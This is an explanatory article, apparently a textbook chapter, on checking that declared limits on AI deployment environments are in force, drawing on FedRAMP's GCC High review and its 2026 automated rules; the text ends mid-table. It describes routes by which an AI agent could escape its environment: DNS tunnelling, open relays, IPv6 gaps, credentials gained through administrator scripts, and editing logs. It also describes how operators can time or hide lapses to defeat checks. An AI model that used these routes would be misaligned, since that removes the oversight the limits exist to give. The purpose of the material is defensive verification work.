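# Checking that declared limits on AI deployment environments are in force

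## What it means to check that a limit is in force

A deployment environment consists of the machines, networks, accounts, permissions and connected tools within which an AI system runs. The company that runs the system (the operator) can restrict that environment, for example by cutting the internet connection, capping the computing power, or withholding permission to open new accounts. A restriction becomes a declared limit once the operator tells an authority about it. Checking that the limit is in force is difficult because the authority does not run the computers, its staff have often never visited the buildings that house them, and an engineer can change the relevant setting in a few seconds.

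Versions of this problem predate AI. Banks, hospitals and government agencies also depend on computers that somebody else runs, and most of the methods for checking them come from ordinary computer security. AI adds a difficulty because the software inside the environment may try to escape.

### Why a law might accept limits on the environment

A duty of bounded operation would require an operator to keep its system's actions within some known range. To meet it, the operator can argue that the model is unable to take a forbidden action or reliably refuses to, or that the model's surroundings prevent the action. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls the first kind of claim "intrinsic" and the second "control-based". (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) Control-based claims rest on design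 choices such as disabling tools or the network. One of the paper's examples is "System X cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints."

Limits on the deployment environment are likely to appeal to regulators because engineers know how to read and test a firewall rule, while nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which calls for guarantees that limit what autonomous systems can do, notes that mathematical proof is easiest for short programs with simple properties. The software around an AI system is closer to that description than the AI itself.

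*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) bases the argument for isolation on two claims. The first is that the operator has restricted the environment so that the system can influence the world only through a few intended channels, and the second is that the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through those channels. The paper rates the approach as strong on practicality but weak on scalability, meaning that it is unlikely to carry over to much more powerful systems. Checking a declared limit tests only the first claim. An authority could prove that an agent can reach only two outside addresses and still not know how much damage the agent could do through them.

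Actual proposals go less far than one might expect. *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which ControlAI, a non-profit concerned with the risks of superintelligence, sent to the US government, contains two relevant prohibitions. Under "No Unbounded AIs", nobody could develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case about its capabilities of concern. Under "No Environmental Breakout", a system must not escape its designated environment. This ban also covers permitted access to outside networks if the regulator judges that level of access inherently unsafe.

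That wording does not let an operator meet the whole duty just by restricting the environment. Declared limits would still matter, because somebody has to designate the environment and the limits are natural evidence for a safety case. The regulator could also object to an outside address that the operator had openly permitted. Compute thresholds in current law are of little help here. As Ansari pointed out in *Beyond Training* (2026), they apply to a model's training and do not cover how it runs afterwards.

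### A company with four limits

Suppose a company declares to an authority that its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools,

1. can reach only two named outside addresses;
2. can use at most 64 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation);
3. cannot create accounts or credentials;
4. writes logs that it cannot alter.

A limit defines what an agent can and cannot do, so it is breached as soon as a forbidden action becomes possible, whether or not the agent ever takes it. For example, a forbidden network route could be open for a year without any connection over it appearing in the traffic records.

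The address limit is breached if any route is open from the agent's machines to a third destination. Web traffic is the obvious route, and name lookups are easier to miss. Before a computer connects to a site, it requests the site's numerical address from a directory service. The service can pass that request on to outside servers, and a program can hide data in the name it looks up. Relays are a worse problem. If one of the two permitted addresses belongs to a service that fetches any web page on request, the agent can read most of the web without contacting a third address. This doesn't breach the declaration as worded, so a sensible authority would want the wording to rule it out.

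The GPU cap is broken when more than 64 GPUs work for the agent at the same time, no matter who owns or rents them. But chips differ in speed, so a count only loosely limits computing power. ControlAI would instead require a licence for data centres above $10^{17}$ operations per second. Sixty-four chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second total $6.4 \times 10^{16}$, which is below that threshold. If the company replaces them with chips twice as fast, the total rises to $1.28 \times 10^{17}$, which is above the threshold, but the company's declaration is still true.

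An agent breaches the third limit if it can obtain any new means of logging in, whether a user account, a password or an access key. Roundabout ways count. An agent without permission to create accounts may have permission to edit a script that runs with an administrator's rights, and that comes to the same thing. (Cloud machines also receive short-lived access tokens automatically, all day long. The company has to state whether it means those.)

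The limit on logs is not in force if the agent can delete or rewrite a record, or turn off the recording. Even when the limit is in force, the agent may leave events out of a log it writes itself, and the company's staff may be free to edit the logs, because the declaration binds only the agent.

### Control planes, egress and drift

Most companies that rent computing power never touch the machines. They send requests to the cloud provider's management interface, called the control plane, to create a machine, attach it to a network, or let an account read certain storage. The provider's software checks whether the account making the request has permission, carries out the request if so, and normally records it. The company in the example would set most of its limits through the control plane, using a firewall rule, a quota, a set of permissions and a lock on the log storage.

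That makes the control plane a good place to look. A few queries return the settings of every machine in an account, and the answers come from the provider's systems instead of the operator's paperwork. (An operator that owns its data centre runs its own control plane, and then the answers are the operator's word again.)

FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies, defines a "top-level administrative account" as a customer's most privileged account, typically with complete control over resources, users, privileges and the account itself. Whoever holds this account can remove most limits within minutes, though some providers offer storage locks that even the holder cannot lift before a set date. An authority checking whether the four limits are secure should ask early who holds the account and whether the agent could ever act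 through it.

Egress is network traffic leaving the environment. Inspectors often check limits on it by confirming that a machine cannot open outward connections, but this misses data sent in replies. Common firewalls let a machine answer any connection they have admitted from outside, so a machine that accepts such connections can send data out without opening one itself.

Drift is a difference that has arisen between the approved configuration and the one now running. FedRAMP lists changes to configurations, deployed software, privileges and running processes among its common forms. Drift is rarely malicious. For example, an engineer might open a network route to fix an outage and forget to close it. Many companies keep the approved configuration in files that software uses to build the real machines and networks (infrastructure as code), and changes made by hand to the running system do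 not appear in those files.

### Five questions

Somebody who reports having checked a limit may have answered any of these:

1. Does the declaration state the limit precisely?
2. Has anyone configured it?
3. Does it work?
4. Does it cover every machine and account in scope?
5. Has it held between checks?

A yes to one leaves the next open, and a good deal of false comfort comes from sliding down the list without noticing.

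It is hard to state a limit precisely. The specimen claim about "external databases or internet endpoints" leaves unclear whether a database is external if a sister company runs it, and whether the server that supplies security updates is an internet endpoint. Until somebody decides, no test of the claim can fail. One drafting technique is to restrict only things that people can measure. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, which would ban superintelligent AI and restrict certain resources used to develop it, requires those resources to be "measurable by reference to quantity, capacity or throughput". A limit of "at most 64 GPUs" would meet that requirement, unlike one of "modest computing resources". An MP introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, as Out-Law News noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* (2026).

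A company may declare a limit precisely without implementing it on its machines. For example, it might list both permitted addresses, but the engineer who was supposed to write the firewall rule moves to another job, and the request stays in a queue.

A rule can exist without enforcing the limit. The internet uses two addressing systems, the older IPv4 and the newer IPv6. If a rule blocks every IPv4 destination except the two permitted ones, a machine with a working IPv6 connection can still reach much of the rest of the internet. An inspector will miss this gap by only reading the rule, but will find it by trying to connect from the machine. FedRAMP distinguishes between verification, which confirms that the provider has fulfilled the specified practices, and validation, which confirms that the measures support the expected security outcome.

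A check also has to consider scope. Suppose the cloud provider enforces the GPU cap and refuses the company's request for a sixty-fifth chip, but the research team has a second account with a different provider, paid for with a company credit card. The cap does not apply to that account.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a user who runs an AI bot in an isolated part of an Amazon server and confirms, from a hardware-signed report, that exactly the right software has loaded. The bot sends every prompt to a language model that runs at Anthropic. The check was sound, but the prompts still left the isolated environment because the model was outside the boundary of the check. Some designs deliberately create more such boundaries. *Safe AI should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* proposes splitting a system into components such as a planner, a retriever,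 a coder and a verifier, each with a restricted scope. That may well be safer, but an inspector then has to examine a separate set of permissions for each component.

Time is the last problem. The address limit may cover every machine on Monday and again on Friday, and lapse on Wednesday, when an engineer opens the firewall for an hour to install an update. A check that looks at the current state catches the lapse only by landing inside it. If a check takes a moment and runs once a day, and the lapse comes at a random time, the chance is 1 in 24, or about 4%. With twenty such lapses in a year, at unrelated times on different days, the chance that some check lands on at least one of them is

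$$1 - \left(\tfrac{23}{24}\right)^{20} \approx 57\%.$$

A single annual inspection has a 1 in 8,760 chance of catching a given one-hour lapse. The control plane's record of changes is much more likely to reveal the lapse than periodic inspections are, because its entries remain after the lapse ends, provided that somebody reads the record and nobody could delete from it.

Monitoring that is called "continuous" may still have gaps between checks. FedRAMP calls such repeated activities "persistent", and its definition allows irregular timing and waiting periods between cycles. FedRAMP notes that the term roughly matches the "historical misuse" of the word "continuous" in federal security policy. An authority told that monitoring is continuous should ask how long the longest gap is.

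### Hashes and signatures

Two tools from cryptography turn up again and again in methods for checking computers at a distance.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a fingerprint. The commonly used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given fingerprint. An authority that has approved the company's firewall file can therefore keep just the 64 characters and, a year later, ask for the file again, hash it and compare. When hardware records the fingerprint of software or settings it has loaded, engineers call that fingerprint a measurement. They compare it with a reference value, which is the fingerprint that the approved software should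 produce.

A match shows that the file is the approved one, but not that its rules are good or that the machine is running the file rather than just storing it.

Hashes can also protect a log. Let $H$ be the hash function and $e_n$ the $n$-th entry, and compute

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. Each fingerprint then depends on every entry before it. If the company sends the latest one to the authority every hour, nobody can rewrite last week's entries without producing a mismatch. The chain is no help against an event that the agent never logged, or logged falsely in the first place. Chips that record their own start-up use a similar construction, as Gloria Z describes: the hardware folds the hash of each loading stage into a running measurement.

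A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the message's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits both the key and that exact message. This check doesn't show whose key it is. In remote attestation, hardware signs a report on the software it has loaded, and Gloria Z writes that without a chain of certificates leading back to the manufacturer, a verifier knows only that "some key signed the hash". The check also doesn't show that the message was true when signed or is still true. If the company signs a statement on Monday that its firewall has two exceptions, the signature will still be valid on Friday even if the firewall has five by then.

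### Mistakes and deception

Suppose the authority sends the company a script that lists every machine and its open routes, and asks for the output. An honest company that has forgotten about a test machine will find it in the list and shut it down. But a company that wants to hide the machine can delete a line from the output, or run the script in an account set up for the purpose. The script is therefore an excellent check for honest mistakes but close to worthless when the company intends to deceive the authority.

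Ansari found this pattern across the field. Of twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems after training, fifteen already rely on commercial technology in production, but they are ready only for cases where the deployer cooperates and users have low to medium capability. None of the twenty was adequate against a deployer with the capabilities of a state. Ansari's examples of deployer deception are subverting attestation and lying about which model is running. Both are deliberate, and a check designed to find accidents won't necessarily catch them.

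The 1-in-24 chance of detection also applies only if lapses happen at random times. An operator that knows the check runs at noon can open the firewall from one o'clock to two every day without being detected. Checking at unpredictable times restores the 1-in-24 chance, as long as the operator has no warning that would let it close the route before the check.

An operator in between, probably a common type, would rather not know whether it is over the limit. It never lists its cloud accounts, because the list might show that it has more than the declared 64 GPUs, so its managers can sign every declaration in good faith.

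Checks that catch only mistakes are still useful, because an agent can use a route that was left open by accident as easily as one left open on purpose. But the authority should know whether its check could also catch an operator who lies. That requires evidence the operator cannot write or alter, such as the cloud provider's own records, a signature from a chip, or a connection that the inspector attempts in person from a machine of the inspector's choosing. The first two require trusting another party, and a cloud provider may be reluctant to report one of its largest customers.

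## Microsoft GCC High: approval on the basis of documents

Since 2011 the US government has approved cloud systems that it does not run, and until recently it did so mainly by reading what the companies wrote about them. Before 2011, each agency vetted cloud services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security requirements differently. *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011) set up FedRAMP to end the duplication by having one assessment produce a package of evidence that every agency could reuse. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024) replaced that memo, but the document-based process continued. FedRAMP labelled the process "legacy" only in June 2026, as it moved to rules built on repeated automated checks.

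### The document-based process

The process starts from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each control is a required measure, such as encrypting data in transit or recording what administrators do. FedRAMP selects a baseline of controls for each of three sensitivity levels (Low, Moderate and High). The provider then writes a system security plan describing how it implements every control in its baseline. Engineers call this route Rev5, after the catalogue's fifth revision.

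Next the provider hires an independent assessor to test the controls and write a report. Weaknesses go into a "plan of action and milestones", a list of known problems with the steps for fixing them. A senior agency official reads the whole package and decides whether to authorize the service. According to FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook*, an official who authorizes the service accepts the risk of using it. FedRAMP's staff review the package last, and other agencies can then rely on it.

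FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Overview* describes what happens after approval. Every month the provider uploads an updated list of weaknesses and an inventory of the system's components. If its customers' agreements require it, the provider also uploads the raw files from vulnerability scans, which are automated searches for known flaws. Once a year an assessor tests the system again. An assessor who uses the provider's own scans has to watch the provider run them or verify the results some other way. The monthly uploads, however, go from the provider to the agencies, which mostly have to trust the provider's reports between annual assessments.

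VanRoekel had hoped for more, and his memo told the Department of Homeland Security to develop monitoring standards that included "continuously verified operating configurations". The 2026 rules, fifteen years later, are meant to deliver roughly that.

### The review of GCC High

GCC High (Government Community Cloud High) is a version of Office 365 that Microsoft sells for sensitive government data. In March 2026 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reconstructed FedRAMP's review of it from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

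The Justice Department reviewed GCC High before FedRAMP did. An assessor hired by Microsoft evaluated the product, and then the department's own staff did. By early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, had approved it, and she soon deployed it across the department. The package reached FedRAMP that April. In theory FedRAMP had little left to do, because everyone had worked from the same requirements.

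But FedRAMP's reviewers noticed that key material was missing. They concentrated on the data flow diagrams, which show each step data takes between servers and whether it is encrypted on the way. A general statement that the company encrypts its traffic cannot replace these diagrams, because only a description of each step would reveal where encryption is missing. For example, a mail system may have to decrypt a message to scan it for viruses, and should encrypt it again before passing it on. If one server skips the second encryption, an intruder can read the mail there.

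The reviewers wanted diagrams for every service in GCC High. When Microsoft said this was too challenging, the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service, to test whether Microsoft could supply the detail at all. Months later Microsoft sent a white paper about its encryption strategy. The paper didn't show where along its path data is encrypted and decrypted, which was the point of the request. FedRAMP then sent a template showing the level of detail it expected, but Microsoft's diagrams still fell short. For three years, meetings were followed by months of waiting and then by answers that FedRAMP considered incomplete or irrelevant, and one former reviewer told ProPublica that the reviewers never got past Exchange.

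In October 2023 Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review and told Microsoft that it would have to start over if it still wanted authorization. As proof of effort, he cited the 480 hours his staff had spent on the review and the 18 "technical deep dive" sessions they had held. But 480 hours is twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over three and a half years, which seems little for a product of this size.

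Microsoft turned to its largest ally, the Justice Department. At a meeting in December 2023, Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, and criticised FedRAMP's work. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept what the department and the assessor had already found.

A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a new team, which put aside the argument about diagrams and tried to examine evidence from Microsoft. The team got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. Its summary reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. A cover report listed the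 deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and urged agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft.

Microsoft disputes much of this. Lorimer (2026), in *Built on Trust*, called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive", and pointed out that a plan of action and milestones covers the remaining items. Such a plan works well for a known weakness, which someone can describe and promise to fix by a certain date, but it is much less useful for a data flow that no reviewer has seen.

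### Why the reviewers could not reach a finding

FedRAMP's reviewers had only an incomplete description of GCC High from Microsoft. They could check it against the requirements but had no way to check it against the servers, so they could not conclude that the product was secure or that it was insecure. One reviewer told Justice Department officials that the team could not "even quantify the unknowns", and that each time it had managed to see inside a black box it had found a problem. That record justified suspicion about the parts the team had not seen, but it was not evidence of any particular fault in them, and GCC High may have encrypted everything correctly.

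Bergin blamed FedRAMP. He called its requests a "rock fetching exercise" and said that Microsoft's drawings always lacked something because no standard for them existed. A FedRAMP draft of July 2021 did ask providers to mark on each data flow diagram everywhere that encryption protects the data and everywhere it does not, and it listed diagrams without this information among the common quality problems. But the draft appeared more than a year after the review began, and it did not settle how finely a provider should divide its system. A single box labelled "mail processing" could stand for hundreds of servers. Microsoft's complaint therefore seems fair for 2020 and weaker from mid-2021 on, particularly as reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. An authority that checks AI companies could avoid such a dispute by publishing a worked example of an acceptable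 diagram before the first company applies.

Another possible explanation is that Microsoft did not have a complete map of its own architecture. Two people who helped build cloud services for its federal customers told ProPublica that the company's engineers had struggled for years to chart it, and others familiar with the technology blamed decades-old code. If that is right, Microsoft could not have answered quickly even if it had wanted to. An AI company could have the same problem if its agent runs on old, tangled infrastructure. It could declare in good faith that the agent can reach only two outside addresses, without knowing every route that leads out.

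A document can look complete and still mislead by omission. In August 2025, ProPublica described a 125-page security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department that February. In the plan, Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel" who needed access to its government cloud, but it did not mention that some of these people were engineers in China. The statement about escorts was true, and the department's IT agency accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called it a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

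The same arrangement applied to GCC High, though Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. Microsoft acknowledged that its written plan for the Justice Department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told officials about them before 2020. A Justice Department employee told ProPublica that officials learned of the practice from its reporting. People who check a system only by reading about it can question what the author chose to mention, but have to guess what else to ask.

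### In use before approval

FedRAMP allowed agencies to deploy GCC High while the review continued. It also listed the product as "in process" on its public marketplace, which helped advertise it. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that the product met federal standards. Defence contractors such as Boeing bought it too, because the Pentagon required their cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them.

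By late 2024 the reviewers felt they could hardly refuse authorization. In their summary, they noted that refusal would affect several agencies already using the product, and concluded that authorization with conditions was a "better value". Each new customer had made refusal more disruptive without adding evidence that the product was secure.

Dependence on GCC High also changed the incentives of the Justice Department, which was supposed to have checked the product first. The department could not easily stop using it, and Rogers would have had to answer for a serious hack of a product that FedRAMP had never approved. She also had a reasonable argument on the merits, since the department considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centres. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" with her decisions about GCC High.

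A regulator of AI would face the same pressure if it let companies run their agents while it checked the declared limits. Hospitals and banks would build their work around an agent within months, and would then object to losing it over a missing network diagram. The regulator could avoid this by forbidding deployment until the check is finished, but the check would then need to be fast. FedRAMP (2025) admitted that final authorizations had been taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and that it had authorized just over 350 services in 13 years. Few AI models stay current for two years, so a regulator that slow would face constant demands for exceptions. It might do better to grant provisional permission with a limit on the number of customers and a fixed expiry date, so that the permission would lapse automatically if the company supplied no evidence.

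By December 2024, when FedRAMP approved GCC High, clearing the backlog had become its overriding priority. Its board let the final review focus instead on whether agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, later told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Leaving that judgement to agencies is defensible if they can make it, but ProPublica reported that they often lack the staff. By approving GCC High with a warning, FedRAMP therefore passed an unsolved problem to agencies that were less able to solve it.

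### When the company pays its assessor

FedRAMP knew that assessors might hesitate to criticise the companies that paid them, and it encouraged assessors to share their doubts privately. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire, Microsoft's first assessor for GCC High, and Kratos, which replaced it, did this in 2020. Both reportedly said it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information needed for a sufficient assessment.

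Kratos rejects this account. It stands by its official recommendation, says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required, and "absolutely refutes" that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. Coalfire declined to respond. Microsoft said it knew of no private channel and had always answered its assessors' requests. The claim about the two firms comes from one unnamed reviewer, although other people who had worked with FedRAMP confirmed that the channel existed. If the reviewer is right, Kratos told FedRAMP about doubts that an agency would not have found in the firm's official report.

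A former official of the General Services Administration compared the arrangement to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. The agency sees no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards, and says assessors should record any problem as a formal finding. FedRAMP tried to enforce this by putting Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

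Bergin drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that because FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should question them, not the provider, when it distrusts their answers. He had a point, because an authority that repeats the work of the assessors it accredits gains little from having them. But an assessor can only test what the provider shows it. The authority could fix the payment problem by choosing the assessor itself and collecting the fee from the company, but it would still need a rule for when the company does not hand over the diagrams, and the simplest is to treat the limit as unproven.

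### An indictment over security statements

False statements to FedRAMP can lead to prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) announced charges against Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at a company that sold a cloud platform to the Army and other agencies. The announcement did not name the company, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform's security* (2025) identified it as Accenture Federal Services. Hillmer faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison.

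In June 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised the allegations in *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*. Prosecutors say that between March 2020 and November 2021, security plans for the platform described controls such as multi-factor authentication and continuous monitoring as "fully implemented" when they were not. Presentations to assessors and Army officials allegedly used old diagrams of the system. According to the Justice Department, Hillmer also told others to hide the platform's true state during tests and demonstrations.

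She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors have not charged, said it had itself brought the matter to the government's attention. On 17 June 2026, AliKhan denied Hillmer's request for a more detailed list of the statements at issue. The case was then still awaiting trial.

Prosecutors say that an outside firm had warned Hillmer that more than a hundred security controls and readiness requirements were not properly in place. That firm was Kratos, so a paid assessor can find serious faults and report them to the company. On the prosecutors' account, however, the government did not hear about them. Requiring assessors to send their findings to the authority and the company at the same time would close that gap.

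The threat of prosecution gives a company a reason not to lie if its declaration is specific enough to be false. "Fully implemented", written beside a named control, is either true or false. The charges also depend on what Hillmer knew, and prosecutors cite repeated warnings as evidence of that knowledge. An operator that has never listed its cloud accounts or mapped its data flows runs much less risk of prosecution. ProPublica found no public sign of a similar case over GCC High. Prosecution is also slow. The indictment came four years after the last alleged conduct, and by then the company had stopped selling the platform.

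### The four limits under such an authorization

Suppose the AI company from the earlier example had taken its agent through this process, with its four limits on outside addresses, GPUs, accounts and logs. The authority would have a written account of how the company enforces each limit. The account of the address limit could be quite informative, because FedRAMP's 2021 draft tells providers to draw every point at which traffic enters or leaves the system and every outside service it uses. The authority would also have an assessor's statement that the measures were in place at the time of the assessment. That statement would be stronger evidence if the assessor had tried to reach a third address than if the assessor had only read the firewall rule and watched the company's demonstration.

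The inventory would be the best evidence for the GPU cap, since anyone can count the chips it lists. But the company writes the inventory, which covers only the system inside a boundary the company has drawn. That boundary could exclude the research team's second account. The inventory might also omit chips that the company adds on the 2nd of the month and returns on the 28th.

The catalogue contains whole families of controls for accounts and logs, but they were written with employees and intruders in mind more than AI agents with software tools. An assessor might correctly confirm that only administrators can create accounts, yet miss that an agent can create one indirectly through an administrator's script.

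All of this assumes a completed review. If an environment were authorized on the terms that GCC High received, the authority would have only the company's description and a note that important parts were missing, so it could not treat any of the four limits as confirmed.

A completed review would also soon be out of date. An assessor returns only once a year, and the monthly scans check mainly for known flaws and unsafe settings, so they may miss a deliberate firewall change that allows one more address.

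## FedRAMP's 2026 rules: repeated automated checks of AI services

FedRAMP's newer route to approval, called 20x, is meant to keep the evidence current by having software check the system every few days. FedRAMP describes the older Rev5 route as based mainly on documented plans and 20x as based mainly on measured outcomes. Several AI services have gone through 20x or its pilots, so it is a useful test of what routine official checks can establish about the environment an AI system runs in.

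### The Consolidated Rules

FedRAMP launched 20x in March 2025 and tested it in two pilots. The second ran from November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). In June 2026 FedRAMP published the Consolidated Rules for 2026, a single rulebook for both routes, and announced in *Propelling Change* (2026) that 20x was no longer just a pilot.

Certificates now come in four classes, from A (minimal assurance) to D (significant assurance). Classes B, C and D roughly match the old Low, Moderate and High levels. According to FedRAMP (2026), the classes let a provider invest more as agencies take an interest. For Class A, a provider can rely largely on another recent audit, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accountant describes how a company's security controls operated over a period. Class D exists under Rev5 but is not yet open under 20x. FedRAMP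 proposed the requirements for a 20x pilot of it in October 2026.

Each rule contains a term that sets how binding it is, and FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) defines these terms. A provider that fails a MUST rule can lose its certificate. A provider may depart from a SHOULD rule if it weighs the consequences and documents its decision. MAY rules are optional.

New 20x applicants have had to follow most of the rulebook since 4 July 2026. The same rules apply to existing certificate holders from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until their next independent assessment starts. FedRAMP's schedule sets separate dates for the rules on how often to check, which apply from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. According to *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the last grace periods end on 1 February 2028, and services that still do not comply lose their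 certificates that day. Rev5 closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027, but FedRAMP will keep existing Rev5 certificates active until at least the end of 2028.

FedRAMP now revises the rules about once a month. The check intervals did not change between June and 1 December 2026, but on 8 October FedRAMP changed "MUST" to "SHOULD" in the rule that Class B providers supply historical metrics. An authority that refers to these rules in its own regulations should cite a dated version.

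### The indicators closest to a declared limit

The 20x route is built on Key Security Indicators (KSIs), short statements of security outcomes that a provider must show to be true. There are currently 46. The provider chooses how to measure each one, and FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* advises that each should measure "things your business cares about". That is reasonable advice for protecting customers' data, because a company that leaks it will lose customers. It is less suited to a limit that the company accepted only because a regulator insisted, such as a cap on its own computing power.

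Three of the indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) come close to a declared limit. One of them, "Restricting Network Traffic", requires a provider to keep reviewing its machines to ensure they are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic". It does not specify which traffic is appropriate, so a firewall could satisfy it whether it permits two outside addresses or two thousand.

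"Automating Configuration Management" is more useful. It requires that the configuration be "managed using automation and persistently reviewed for drift", and FedRAMP defines drift as a deviation from the "intended and assessed state". If the assessor approved a firewall with two exceptions, a third one is drift, so this indicator can enforce whatever the operator declared. But its usefulness depends heavily on who can change the intended state. Many tools look for drift by comparing the running system with the files that describe it. If an engineer adds the third exception to those files, the system will match them and the tool will report nothing.

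"Enforcing Intended State" also requires the software to "automatically enforce" the intended state. A tool that runs every ten minutes and closes any unapproved route would cut a six-hour opening to ten minutes at most. FedRAMP publishes this indicator in an optional and a mandatory version. It is not among the seven KSIs that a Class A provider must address. The optional version is presumably for Class B and the mandatory one for the classes above it, but an authority should confirm which version applies to a given provider.

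### Evidence that software can read

Under 20x, a Security Decision Record replaces the long system security plan. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires it in two forms, one for people to read and one in JSON for programs to process. For each KSI, the provider explains its measures and how often they run, and shows that they work. Class C providers must also supply any daily results they have from the past year. An applicant must show the state of its system as checked within the previous seven days (FedRAMP, 2026).

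This is a large improvement on the review of Microsoft's GCC High, in which reviewers spent years asking for diagrams. An authority can load a year of daily results into a program and see on which days a check failed or did not run. But a JSON file can contain false statements just as a PDF can, so the source of the values matters. FedRAMP calls reproducible data collected directly from an authoritative source "deterministic telemetry", and bars anyone from using generative AI to produce it.

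In practice, most providers are still only "partially automated", according to the assessment firm Schellman. Its assessors therefore have to record where the automation stops and whether its results are accurate. They now review scripts and code live instead of requesting evidence packages in advance.

A provider can also leave an indicator unmet if it records an accepted reason and the resulting risk to customers. This makes sense for FedRAMP, whose job is to inform agencies about risk. It would make little sense for a declared limit, because the operator would be declaring a restriction and explaining in the same file why it was not in place.

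### A field study of the pilot

*Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) is a participant's field report, with no control group, on the first 20x pilot in spring and summer 2025. The RMF is the Risk Management Framework, the US government's standard procedure for managing cyber risk. Teuscher led the submissions of several cloud products, joined FedRAMP's working groups and had been through a Rev5 assessment before.

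Its main finding is that 20x can take little work for a company that already builds its systems in an orderly way. A Rev5 security plan often runs to 800 or 1,000 pages. Teuscher's team prepared its pilot submission with one or two full-time engineers, who used AI tools and reused material from earlier audits. Much of the evidence already existed as a by-product of development, such as approvals of changes and the file in which an infrastructure tool records what it has built. Early design choices also saved work. The team wanted no operating systems to maintain in its FedRAMP environment, so it found a way to run its vulnerability scanner inside a container (an isolated software package) instead of on a server. The pilot's goal was to validate at least 80% of requirements automatically.

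The study offers useful lessons about cost but much less evidence about whether the checks find faults. Teuscher did not plant errors to see if the software would catch them, or compare what 20x and Rev5 found in the same system. Teuscher had also worked for a company that sells compliance software, and people in that business have reason to favor automation.

Teuscher's last lesson is to aim for an accurate, continuing assessment of risk instead of a perfect score, so an application can succeed even if a KSI is only partly met. An authority checking a declared limit must be stricter, because an agent still has internet access if 199 of an operator's 200 machines are cut off from the internet but the agent can use the last one.

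### Verification and validation of a firewall

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses a firewall example to explain its two kinds of check, verification and validation. Suppose a provider states in its documents that firewall rules block certain traffic. To verify this, the provider confirms that the rules are in place, preferably by letting assessors see how it deploys them from a master copy. To validate it, the provider confirms that the firewall is blocking the traffic, for example by showing assessors how much the firewall blocked and how much it let through. Assessors must then examine the measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and FedRAMP tells them "don't simply review documentation or screenshots".

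The suggested traffic figures are weak evidence for a limit on egress. A firewall counts only the traffic that reaches it. If a machine has a second connection that bypasses the firewall, neither figure includes the traffic on that connection, and the firewall may still show thousands of blocked attempts a day. A count of zero blocked attempts doesn't help either, because the agent may never have tried a forbidden address or the firewall may be disconnected.

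A better validation is to attempt a connection from the agent's own machine to a forbidden address and check that it fails. The tester should then connect to a permitted address from the same machine. If that fails too, the test program may be broken, so the first failure doesn't show that the limit is in force.

### How often providers must check

The required frequency depends on the class. The intervals below come from FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), and all of them are maximums.

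| Class | Check of machines' status | Search for drift | Automated methods per KSI | Annual independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SHOULD, every month | SHOULD, every 3 months | MAY, no minimum | MAY |
| B | MUST, every 7 days | SHOULD, every month | SHOULD, at least 1 | MUST |
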